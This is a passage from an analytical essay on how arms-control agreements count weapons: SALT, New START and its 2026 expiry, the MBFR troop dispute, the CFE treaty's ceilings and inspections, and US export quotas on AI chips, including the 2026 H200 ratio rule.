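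SALT II lowered the overall ceiling from 2,400 to 2,250 by the end of 1981. To comply, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap 254 launchers or bombers and the United States 33. The American total included more than 200 bombers in storage, so the United States could have made its cut from those alone. The limit of 1,320 on multiple-warhead launchers was much looser. The Soviet Union could still add 568. The United States could add 271, because its three bombers fitted with long-range cruise missiles also counted toward the limit. The equal ceilings satisfied Jackson's principle but let both countries expand the weapons that worried them most.

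In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put the SALT II treaty aside, and it never came into force. Both countries said they would observe its limits anyway, and broadly did until the United States exceeded them in 1986.

### Better missiles in the same silos

Article IV of the Interim Agreement allowed both countries to modernise their missiles and replace old ones. The United States put Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each in 550 of its 1,054 silos. If the other 504 missiles carried one warhead each, the silos held:

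504 + (550 × 3) = 2,154 warheads

With one warhead in each silo there would have been 1,054, so the number of warheads had doubled without any change in the number of launchers. The Soviet Union followed with the SS-18, which could carry ten warheads and went into about 308 silos. Those silos alone could hold around 3,080 warheads.

The negotiators had tried to restrict the growth of missiles by limiting the size of their silos. Neither side could "significantly" enlarge its silos, which Smith and Semenov agreed meant increasing their dimensions by no more than 10 to 15 percent. But a silo 15 percent wider has 32 percent more volume (1.15² ≈ 1.32), and one that is also 15 percent deeper has 52 percent more. SALT II later set the limit at a 32 percent increase in volume.

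The agreement also banned converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the two delegations could not agree on what a heavy missile was. The Americans declared that they would treat any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one as heavy. The Soviet Union did not accept this definition and replaced many of its SS-11 missiles with the considerably larger SS-19, which carried six warheads. American critics called this a breach of faith, but it broke no agreed rule. SALT II then made the SS-19 the dividing line between light and heavy missiles.

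### Why they counted launchers

Counting launchers suited the available means of inspection. Neither country allowed foreign inspectors on its territory, so both relied on satellites and other "national technical means" and promised not to conceal what the limits covered. Satellites could spot silos, which take many months to build and cannot be moved, but they could not see spare missiles stored in a warehouse or count the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

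The 1,320 limit raised a new verification problem, because a launcher for a missile with one warhead may look the same as a launcher for a missile with six. *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), a November draft of SALT II in the Ford Presidential Library, already set aside a separate protocol for verifying this limit. The final treaty solved the problem by counting by type. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if some carried only one. Likewise, once a type of launcher had fired such a missile in a test, all launchers of that type counted toward the limit.

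The rule affected two missile fields in Ukraine, at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. The CIA counted 120 SS-11 launchers there in 1972. The Soviet Union later had SS-19 launchers in the same fields, and the two types looked much alike from above. The Soviet Union agreed to count all the launchers at both sites as multiple-warhead launchers. This overstated its force, but it could avoid similar overcounts in future by building launchers that looked different.

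The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two countries signed in 1991, limited warheads and counted them by assigning an agreed number to each type of missile. Ten missiles of a type rated at three warheads counted as thirty warheads, however many they carried. By then inspectors could visit the bases and check that no missile carried more warheads than its rating.

New START, which Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed in 2010, went further and counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile. It still counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it carried. Each country could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers including those not deployed. Inspectors could make up to eighteen visits a year.

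The last figures the two countries exchanged show what this did to the count. On 1 September 2022 the United States had 1,420 warheads by the treaty's rules. It had 43 deployed heavy bombers, so the missiles accounted for 1,377. American bombers do not normally have nuclear weapons on board in peacetime, and on an ordinary day the number of warheads actually mounted was therefore about 1,377. Suppose that in a crisis crews loaded each bomber with sixteen weapons, which is within the capacity of both American types:

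1,377 + (43 × 16) = 2,065 warheads

The United States would then have 2,065 weapons ready for use, 515 above the ceiling of 1,550, while its treaty count stayed at 1,420. The negotiators accepted this partly because bomber weapons sit in storage, where counting them would require far more intrusive inspections. Bombers also take hours to reach their targets, which makes them less useful than missiles for a surprise attack. Both countries understood the undercount and could benefit from it, but the side with the larger bomber capacity benefited more.

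### The end of New START

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump at first called this a "good idea", according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, but his government never formally replied.

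New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Some reports described a handshake deal to observe the limits for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman said any extension would have to be formal, and the White House spokeswoman, asked whether the two countries had agreed to keep to the terms, answered "Not to my knowledge" (The Straits Times, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). Lewis and Stein saw little agreement on what a later treaty might contain (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026).

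Neither side began an immediate build-up after the treaty expired. Washington had accused Russia of violating the inspection rules but never of exceeding the limits, and Russia says it will stay within them as long as the United States does. Without inspections, though, neither side can be as sure of the other's warhead numbers, and either could add warheads to existing missiles much faster than it could build new missiles.

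### China and the question of equal numbers

Trump and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, want China in any new agreement. Jeffrey Lewis, a scholar of nuclear weapons, cites the latest official American figures for the three stockpiles: 3,748 warheads for the United States in 2023, and in 2026 about 4,600 for Russia and more than 600 for China. China is on course to have more than 1,000 by 2030. A ratio based on existing strength, like the one agreed at Washington in 1922, would be roughly 6:8:1.

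The public dispute has been over whether China should join talks at all, not over a ratio of this sort. China has refused because, it says, its forces are on a different scale. Its foreign ministry repeated in October 2026 that taking part would be neither fair nor reasonable, according to UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. China has traditionally demanded that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. In 2020 it said it would "be happy to" join if the United States came down to China's level, which the American Security Project (2020) calculated would mean a 95 percent cut. On the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2026 estimates, which include retired warheads, the cut would be about 88 percent, from 5,042 warheads to 620.

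The United States will therefore not meet China's condition of equality by reducing its own forces, and letting China build up is no more attractive to Washington. The American Security Project warned that bringing China under New START's limits would encourage it to expand until it reached them. The Japan Times (2020) argued that either China accepts a lower number or the United States and Russia accept Chinese parity, with no third option. The Atlantic Council (2021) considered another arrangement, in which American and Russian cuts would depend on a Chinese freeze, but China would still have fewer weapons for as long as it lasted.

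Equal ceilings are also less reassuring when there are three parties. If the United States, Russia and China may each have 1,550 warheads, the United States faces 3,100 held by two rivals that might act together. Britain's old two-power standard would require it to have as many as both combined. But if Russia also insists on equality with the United States, both demands can be met only if China has none. Hvylya reports a similar argument by Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. They think the United States cannot let Russia and China each match it, and that those two will not accept a combined total below the American one. The Arms Control Association's *The Three-Competitor Future* objects that deterrence is not a simple mathematical problem. If the United States added warheads to match both rivals combined and each of them sought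 parity with it, the buildup would never end.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits or timetable. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump said before the meeting that China had asked whether the United States would cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons if China stopped building. If he described the request accurately, China was asking for less than equality, since the cut would leave the United States with about 1,750 warheads, nearly three times as many as China has now. Xi's published statement did not repeat the demand for deep cuts first, although that may mean little.

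Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposed after the summit that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the old New START limit. All three are already under it. He puts the United States at 659, Russia at 540 and China at about 492. China would have about 642 if every launcher held a missile, and satellite images do not easily show which silos are empty. Counting every silo as full, as the SALT agreements did, would avoid disputes over which ones are. Under either counting method, China could deploy no more than 700. Lewis acknowledges that his limit would not stop China from moving toward parity in warheads, since it could put several on each missile, as the two superpowers did in the 1970s.

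Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), prefers that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces and pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. This would restrict warheads that Lewis's proposal does not limit, but satellites cannot count them, so the five countries would have to admit inspectors or take one another's word. As of early December 2026, the United States was not negotiating limits with either Russia or China.

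## Troops and tanks in Europe: a dispute over the count, and a treaty that settled it by inspection

The SALT agreements limited missile silos, which satellites could photograph. In the same years, the Western alliance NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact tried to limit soldiers, who are much harder to count from space. Their talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) opened in Vienna in October 1973. The talks covered troops in West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on the Western side and in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the Eastern side. They ended in February 1989 without an agreement, mainly because the two alliances could not agree on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had.

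### The common ceiling and the disputed 150,000 men

NATO proposed a ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops for each side. Brady (1981), in *Negotiating European Security*, gives the 1973 Western estimates as 925,000 for the Warsaw Pact and 777,000 for NATO. On those figures, the Pact would have had to withdraw about 225,000 troops and NATO about 77,000.

The Pact replied that the two sides were already equal and should each cut their troops by about 17 percent. By Western figures, this would have left the Pact with about 768,000 men and NATO with 645,000. An equal-percentage cut keeps the existing ratio, as a freeze does, so it suits whichever side is ahead.

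The Pact gave no figures to support its claim until June 1976, when it declared 805,000 ground troops in the area as of 1 January. The Western estimate for the same date was more than 150,000 higher. NATO governments also thought the Pact outnumbered them by more than 150,000, according to a press report of December 1976 in Papers Past. The disputed soldiers therefore made up nearly all of the Eastern superiority that NATO wanted to remove.

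Under an equal ceiling, each side's cut is its baseline minus the ceiling. Taking the Western estimate as 955,000, the Pact's cut would have been:

805,000 − 700,000 = 105,000 on the Eastern count

955,000 − 700,000 = 255,000 on the Western count

If the West had accepted the Eastern count when its own was right, the Pact would have removed 105,000 men and kept 850,000. NATO, which a briefing by the CIA (1976) put at 790,000, would have cut 90,000 to reach the ceiling. The Pact would have outnumbered NATO by 21 percent both before and after the treaty. Western intelligence would also have kept counting 150,000 Pact men above the ceiling, so the dispute over the baseline would have become an accusation of cheating.

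### Who counted as a soldier

The two sides may have counted different people as soldiers. One army uses its own troops to build roads or run railways, while another hires civilians. NATO's notes for its count (1977) appear to leave out paramilitary forces. A CIA memorandum (1973) took about 10,000 East Germans off the ground total because they operated air-defence missiles and belonged with the air forces. It also raised the estimate of Pact air forces from 112,000 to about 202,000, partly by redefining categories. In 1976 the Pact declared 182,300 air force personnel, much closer to the new Western figure than to the old one. The Eastern data were therefore not simply invented, at least for the air forces.

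Western estimates also shifted. In July 1973 two National Security Council staff members, Phillip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, warned Kissinger that the American data were "turning to jelly", according to an *Editorial Note* in the US government's published diplomatic records. The CIA had just found at least 70,000 more Soviet ground troops in the area, raising its estimate from 390,000 to about 460,000. Four months later, in Vienna, the West gave 460,000 as the Soviet total.

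An estimate of this kind depends heavily on how fully the units are manned. Satellites can find a division's barracks and tanks, but analysts have to judge how many of its posts are filled. If they assumed that Pact units were at 95 percent strength when the true figure was 80 percent, they would have counted 955,000 men where there were 804,000. There is no evidence that they made this particular mistake, but an error of that size would explain the gap.

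The third explanation is deception. The Pact had an obvious motive, since 805,000 was close enough to NATO's total to support its claim of equality. Bluth, who used Warsaw Pact archives, finds that the Pact wanted to keep its advantages while limiting West Germany's forces. That suggests Pact leaders did not believe their own claim of equality, though their advantage may have been more in weapons than in men. In its 1976 briefing, the CIA put the Pact's tanks in Central Europe at 18,400 and NATO's at 9,000.

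According to a document published by Mastny and Byrne (2005), an internal Pact discussion about whether to publish its figures included a warning that the numbers must be accurate, because the West already knew them to within about 10,000 men and would expose a lie. If Western intelligence had been that good in 1976, the Eastern figure must have been false or based on a very narrow definition. But the discussion took place much later, before the Pact published its data in 1989, so it is weak evidence about the earlier count. The Eastern figure probably reflected both narrow definitions and deliberate understatement, but these sources do not show how much each contributed.

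### Attempts to negotiate around the count

In June 1978 the Pact accepted the ceiling of 700,000, but only if the West accepted the Pact's data. The Pact had conceded the form of the limit, but the two sides still disagreed over the size of the cuts.

In December 1979 the West proposed a smaller step, in which the United States would withdraw 13,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union 30,000. The two sides would at first need to agree only on the numbers of American and Soviet ground troops. The Pact offered to withdraw 20,000 Soviet soldiers instead, and argued that the real total was 40,000 because the Soviet Union had already withdrawn 20,000 on its own. In November 1980 the Pact proposed a three-year freeze on each alliance's forces, based on the data already presented. By the Western count, the Pact would have exceeded its limit by 150,000 men from the first day.

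The alliances also disagreed about whether to set one ceiling for each side, as NATO wanted, or a separate one for each country, as the Pact wanted. Brady attributes the Pact's demand to fear of West Germany, which under a single ceiling could have enlarged its army to make up for British, Belgian or Dutch cuts. The Pact apparently dropped the demand in 1980.

In December 1985, according to the Senate report in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*, the West offered to set the data dispute aside, make small American and Soviet cuts first, and use intensive inspections to build up an agreed count. The Pact refused, saying that such inspections were excessive for such a limited agreement. Six months later, the Pact proposed much larger cuts from the Atlantic to the Urals and accepted that inspectors might have to visit.

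### Equal ceilings for five kinds of weapon

Weeks before a new negotiation opened in Vienna in March 1989, the Warsaw Pact published detailed figures for its forces for the first time. Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze said that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. American officials objected that the Pact had inflated NATO's strength by counting navies and American forces with missions outside Europe. But one of them called the figures "in the right ballpark", according to the newspaper's *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*.

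The negotiators now mainly limited weapons instead of soldiers. NATO's chief fear was a sudden attack by tanks and artillery, and inspectors can count tanks more easily than men. Twenty-two states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, known as CFE, in Paris on 19 November 1990. It set equal ceilings for two "groups" of states, which were NATO and the Warsaw Pact under another name. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the treaty's limits, and its history of the American inspection agency gives the holdings that states declared in November 1990:

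| Weapon | Ceiling for each group | Limit for any one state | One state's share of both ceilings | NATO's holdings | Warsaw Pact's holdings | Soviet holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 33% | 25,091 | 33,191 | 20,694 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 33% | 34,453 | 42,949 | 29,348 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 | 34% | 20,620 | 26,953 | 13,828 |
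| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 38% | 5,939 | 8,372 | 6,445 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 38% | 1,736 | 1,701 | 1,330 |

On these figures the Pact had to give up about 13,200 tanks, or 40 percent of its total, and NATO about 5,100, or 20 percent. NATO had gained weapons the month before, when a united Germany took over East Germany's arsenal.

Within the equal ceiling, a fixed ratio that negotiators called the sufficiency rule allowed each country no more than about a third of all the limited weapons in the area. In practice this restricted only the Soviet Union, since no other country had nearly as many. NATO first proposed 30 percent. The Soviet Union wanted 35 to 40 percent, and then at least 40 as its alliance began to break up. In September 1990 the East European countries sided with NATO, because every extra Soviet tank would have reduced their own share of the group's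 ceiling.

Shevardnadze and the US Secretary of State, James Baker, settled the matter in October by raising some of the totals, which gave the Soviet Union a number it could accept and kept its share close to the percentage NATO wanted. NATO had originally proposed 16,500 artillery pieces for each group, or 33,000 in all. The Soviet Union's final limit of 13,700 would have been 42 percent of that total, but it was 34 percent of the 40,000 in the treaty.

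NATO at first wanted to count only tanks of at least 26 metric tons, while the Pact wanted to start at 16. They agreed on 16.5 tons and a gun of at least 75 millimetres. The treaty did not measure quality, so an old tank counted the same as a new one. NATO then planned to transfer more than 2,500 newer tanks to allies on its flanks and elsewhere, and those allies would destroy older ones. This reduced the number of tanks and improved the average quality of those that remained.

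### The data exchange and the inspections

On 18 November 1990 officials laid out books of military data on tables in Vienna's Hofburg Palace, and delegates walked around collecting copies. Lynn Hansen, an American negotiator, recalled the "aura of a bazaar", according to the inspection agency's history published by the Federation of American Scientists. The CFE books covered twenty-two countries, compared with two in the agreed SALT II missile database, and listed the location and weapons of each unit down to regiments and independent battalions. States had to update the data every year and report any change of more than 10 percent in a unit's holdings within five days.

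Inspectors could then visit a share of each country's declared units and depots. The quota was 20 percent in the first 120 days, 10 percent in each of the three years in which states destroyed their surplus, 20 percent in the next 120 days, and 15 percent a year after that. Inspectors could watch the destruction without any quota. They could also ask to see places the host had not declared, but the host could refuse if it gave reasonable assurances that no weapons limited by the treaty were there.

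These quotas are enough to catch widespread cheating but not isolated cases. If a share p of the declared sites has weapons that a state has not reported, and inspectors visit n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one such site is about:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fifth of the sites are in breach, eleven visits have a 91 percent chance of finding at least one violation. Experts cited in a 1991 Senate report estimated the chance at about 90 percent. The Soviet Union had around 900 sites and could expect some 135 visits a year, so if it cheated at only one site, the chance of discovery in any year was 15 percent. The senators accepted this because a few hidden tanks would make no difference in a war that might involve fifty or a hundred divisions. To find tanks hidden at undeclared places, they relied mostly on satellites, spies and defectors.

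Nobody monitored production, although the United States had at first wanted inspectors at factory gates. Its allies objected that they would lose commercial secrets. The treaty also exempted weapons that were still in manufacture or awaiting export. Czechoslovakia used the export exemption to declare about 5,560 items, which reduced the number it had to destroy. Other countries asked whether it normally exported on that scale.

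Inspection solved the problem that had defeated the MBFR talks, because anyone who doubted the opening count could still check the final one. The opening count remained important because it determined how many weapons each state had to destroy or convert. That number was the difference between the state's limit and its holdings at signature or when the treaty took effect, whichever was greater. Weapons that left the area before signature were not counted.

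### Equipment sent east of the Urals

The treaty covered land as far east as the Urals, the mountains between European Russia and Siberia. By its own figures, the Soviet Union moved about 57,300 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces east of the Urals between early 1989 and the signing. Richard Kerr, the acting director of the CIA, compared the transfer to the "Oklahoma land rush". The Soviet Union put 36,500 of the weapons in storage and sent the rest to units.

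The Soviet Union had 41,580 tanks in the area in July 1988 and declared 20,694 in November 1990. Its final limit was 13,150, slightly below the maximum for any one state, so it had to dispose of about 7,500 tanks under the treaty. It would have had to dispose of about 28,400 if the 1988 count had applied. Reducing the number in the area beforehand broke no rule, since no treaty yet existed. Part of the reduction carried out withdrawals that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had announced in 1988 to wide applause in the West.

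American officials at first thought the Soviet declaration was 20,000 to 40,000 items too low. But Shevardnadze had sent Baker detailed figures on the transfers five weeks before the signing. By January 1991, US intelligence had cut the unexplained difference to 2,000 or 3,000 items, according to the inspection history in the Federation of American Scientists archive.

The remaining complaint was that enough weapons for a large army now stood just outside the limits. In June 1991 the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert 14,500 items east of the Urals by the end of 1995, about a quarter of what it had moved. It also promised not to store the equipment it had moved in sets ready for combat units. This was a political pledge outside the treaty, and no inspectors would check it, but the Soviet Union would leave enough evidence for satellites to see.

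Russia inherited the promise to destroy the weapons and missed the deadline. According to the Federation of American Scientists, General Dmitri Kharchenko told the other parties in late 1995 that destruction cost too much and that weather and neglect had ruined the weapons anyway. In 1996 the other parties gave Russia until 2000. Russia agreed to display the rusting vehicles with their hatches open and let experts examine them.

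### Tanks under naval command

The second Soviet move changed who commanded the weapons without relocating them. The Soviet declaration showed that three army divisions now belonged to the navy, as naval infantry or as a new coastal defence force. They had 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. Soviet officials argued that the treaty did not cover navies, so none of these 3,738 items counted. They also left out 1,701 armoured vehicles belonging to the forces guarding nuclear missiles.

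The other twenty-one states rejected this. Article III counted every weapon of the five kinds in the area unless a listed exception applied, and it listed no exception for naval units. The official American commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III* stresses that it did not matter which organisation had the weapons. When the Soviet defence minister, Dmitriy Yazov, refused to give way in December 1990, the American negotiator James Woolsey told him the United States would accept his position "over my dead body". In February President George Bush refused to send the treaty to the Senate.

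General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, came to Washington in May 1991 with orders from Gorbachev not to return without a solution, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. All the signatories accepted a settlement in Vienna on 14 June, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments* sets out its terms. The naval units kept their weapons, but these counted towards the Soviet Union's limits, and it had to eliminate 3,738 others, many of which it could eliminate east of the Urals. The missile guards could have up to 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the count, on the ground that they provided internal security.

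Both sides applied the numbers literally. The Soviet Union had to eliminate half of the 933 extra tanks inside the treaty area, or 466.5. Its negotiators called it "absurd" to destroy half a tank and agreed to 467. For 753 armoured vehicles, it could simply remove the seats along one side and weld in ammunition racks. These vehicles no longer counted under the treaty because they could no longer carry a full squad.

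The Soviet Union never admitted that its reading of Article III was wrong. But it agreed that from then on all such weapons on land in the area would count, whoever commanded them, unless the documents specifically exempted them. Several senators would have preferred to make the Soviet Union renounce its interpretation. Their concern about precedent was reasonable, but the compromise resolved the problem in practice and allowed the treaty to go ahead.

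### Limits by bloc after the blocs had changed

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, before the treaty took effect, and the Soviet Union collapsed that December. The ceilings survived because each group had already divided its total into national limits, which its members could trade among themselves. In May 1992 the successor states divided the Soviet limits at Tashkent (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, 2023). Getting Ukraine to join was essential, since it had more tanks than the European part of Russia.

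The division fitted badly with the treaty's geographical limits. The negotiators had capped each group's weapons on its northern and southern flanks to prevent a build-up near Norway and Turkey. After Tashkent, Russia could have only 700 tanks and 580 armoured vehicles in active units in its two flank districts, around Leningrad and in the North Caucasus. Its defence minister, Pavel Grachev, demanded a change in 1993, and Russia later said the war in Chechnya made the cuts impossible. In 1996 the parties moved several Russian regions out of the flank zone (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet*, 2022).

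NATO's expansion created a larger mismatch. In 1990 the Soviet limit of 13,150 tanks had left 6,850 for the five other Pact countries. By 2004 all five had joined NATO (Czechoslovakia as two states), but the treaty still placed them in the Eastern group. Under the original limits, NATO members could together have 26,850 tanks, more than twice the total for all the former Soviet republics in the treaty. The three Baltic states, also NATO members by then, had no limits. NATO's actual tank fleets had shrunk far below what the treaty allowed, but Russia had accepted equality between two blocs, and the Eastern bloc no longer existed.

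The parties had tried to correct this in 1999 with an adapted treaty that replaced the bloc ceilings with national and territorial ones. The adapted treaty, published in the Dutch Tractatenblad (2001), also let other European states join. NATO countries would not ratify it until Russia withdrew forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the Istanbul summit where the treaty was signed. The Eurasia Daily Monitor's *NATO and GUAM Countries Hold Firm at CFE Treaty Review Conference* describes how Russia failed to get this condition dropped in 2006. Russia particularly resented limits on moving troops inside its own borders, according to the Hudson Institute.

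Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in December 2007 and stopped sharing data and admitting inspectors. It had resumed neither by the time it formally withdrew in November 2023, during its full-scale war against Ukraine. NATO countries then suspended the treaty.

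## US chip export rules: quotas in processing power and a 50 percent ratio

The American rules on AI chips are unilateral export controls, unlike the treaties on ships, missiles and tanks, which bound the states that signed them. The Commerce Department writes the rules and can change them at any time. They limit what companies may sell abroad but not what the United States itself may own. China has agreed to none of them, declares no count of its chips and admits no inspectors. But the officials who wrote the rules used the same forms as the treaties, including an equal ceiling and two floating ratios.

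### Computer thresholds, 1994 to 2006

Washington restricted sales of fast computers long before AI chips existed, because such machines help to design nuclear weapons and break codes. In the 1990s it measured them in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, using the composite theoretical performance formula. In 1994 it raised the speed at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. The Clinton administration then sorted countries into four groups. For the third group, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, an exporter needed a licence above these speeds:

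| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The government raised the threshold five times in thirty months, trying to keep it above the performance of ordinary office computers. For military buyers, the last threshold was 95 times the first. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, with tanks around it because the export rules classed it as a supercomputer.

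Even after the government raised the thresholds, the formula still treated cheap processors like purpose-built machines, and in 2006 the government replaced it with "adjusted peak performance". The new formula multiplied each processor's speed by 0.9 if it was a vector processor, a type then found mainly in purpose-built supercomputers, and by 0.3 otherwise. An ordinary processor therefore counted a third as much as a vector processor of the same speed.

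In October 2022 the United States returned to fixed performance limits, this time for AI chips sold to China. It tightened the limits a year later, partly to stop Nvidia and other designers from selling chips built to fall just below them, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Naval designers had similarly exploited the 6.1-inch limit on light cruisers. Since 2023 the main limit has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, less than a third of an H100's 15,824.

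### The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last days the Biden administration published a rule to govern sales of AI chips almost everywhere, usually called the AI Diffusion rule. It put no quota on the United States and 18 close allies. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusal. Each remaining country could import 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027:

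790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The ceiling was the same for every country in the middle group, so Malta had the same allocation as India. It limited new shipments. Exporters were to count these from 13 January 2025, and chips that a country already had did not count, according to PRIA's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*, a summary of the regulation.

Three provisions loosened the ceiling. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for one buyer (about 1,700 H100s) did not count towards it. A government that signed a technology security arrangement with Washington could double its allocation. Data-centre companies that passed a security review could install up to 5,064 million TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in one country by the end of 2027, outside that country's quota.

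For the largest cloud companies, the rule set limits as shares of each company's total AI computing power. A company with the highest level of approval could place at most 7 percent in any one country of the middle group, and at most 25 percent outside the United States and the 18 allies. An American company also had to keep at least half at home. An American company with computing power equal to a million H100s could therefore put the equivalent of 70,000 in Malaysia. Once it reached that limit, it had to add 93 elsewhere for every seven it added there, and if it retired old chips at home, its Malaysian allowance would shrink. The rule tied foreign growth to domestic growth without anyone having to predict how fast the industry would expand, as a fixed quota for 2027 required.

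No one ever had to comply with these rules, so there is no record of how the quotas would have worked. Most of the obligations were to begin on 15 May 2025, but a few days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. It formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, through a regulation that mainly restricts Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

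### The 50 percent ratio of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 computes at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously refused such sales by default, but now began to judge each application separately. A chip qualifies if it scores below 21,000 TPP, has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, scores about 20,900 TPP, just under the limit.

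For each product, the seller must show that:

E ≤ 0.5 × U

E is the combined total processing performance (TPP) of all units exported to China and Macau. U is the combined TPP of all units shipped to customers in the United States for use there, from the first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application. All units of a product have the same TPP, so in practice the seller can compare numbers of chips.

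The rule identifies a product by its speed, memory size, power consumption, and two measures of how fast it moves data. A chip made only for China would have no American sales and so no allowance, which ends the earlier practice of designing a special version for that market.

The allowance is cumulative, so a Chinese buyer that enters the market in 2026 can immediately draw on American purchases going back to 2024. It is based on chips shipped, not chips still held. If an American company scraps an H200, China's allowance stays the same, whereas Germany's allowance under the 35 percent ratio of 1935 would have fallen when Britain scrapped a ship. China's allowance grows with American purchases, but once American customers move to newer chips, it stops growing and becomes a fixed cap.

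The seller must also certify that exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. No military or intelligence body may use the chips, directly or remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment. A company that rents out the chips needs the Bureau's permission to pass on model weights trained on them to anyone not named on the licence. Several Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which is hard to reconcile with this condition.

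*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington research institute that favours strong controls, calls these safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. Once chips are in China, a buyer can move them to another owner, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services. The promise not to divert capacity is just as doubtful, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 on the same production lines as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and its chief executive had said that its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand.

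The US government also collects 25 percent of the chips' value. Because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, it charges this as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing.

### How many chips half of American sales would be

Neither Nvidia nor the government has published U. CNAS estimated the resulting allowance for H200s:

2,000,000 sold × 85% in the United States × 50% = 850,000

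Both inputs are rough. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H200, by the end of 2025. CNAS attributed two million of them to the H200 because that chip reached customers only in the second quarter of 2024. The 85 percent is roughly the American share of all AI computing power outside China in early 2025, taken from Epoch AI's survey of large AI supercomputers rather than from sales records. The allowance would be about 560,000 chips if Nvidia sold 1.5 million H200s and 75 percent went to American users, and about 1.1 million if it sold 2.5 million and 90 percent went to them.

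AMD had sold the equivalent of another 97,000 H200s in MI325Xs, which raises the allowance to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS expected little growth after that because American buyers had moved on to better chips. It also assumed that officials would license only the two products covered by the tariff. If they licensed every chip that now qualifies, including the H100, China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

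In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment write that the January rule could allow as many as two million H200 sales, more than CNAS estimates. That would require American customers to have bought four million H200s, nearly as many as all the Hopper chips that Epoch AI thinks Nvidia sold worldwide, so the CNAS figure is more plausible for the H200 alone.

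Even 850,000 would be a large addition for China. CNAS put Chinese production in 2026 at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, the average of two forecasts. One forecast was for 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, and the other was for 600,000 of them plus 100,000 of a newer type. An H200 is about 32 percent faster than a 910C, so the forecasts come to roughly 227,000 and 555,000 H200-equivalents.

### How a 50 percent ratio can shrink a 10:1 lead

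A rule that lets China buy half as many chips as the United States may sound as if it preserves a two-to-one advantage. But the American lead in total computing power is much larger than that, and sales at 2:1 pull it down. Take the invented parties again, with A at 100 units and B at 10. If A buys x units of a chip and B buys half as many, the lead becomes:

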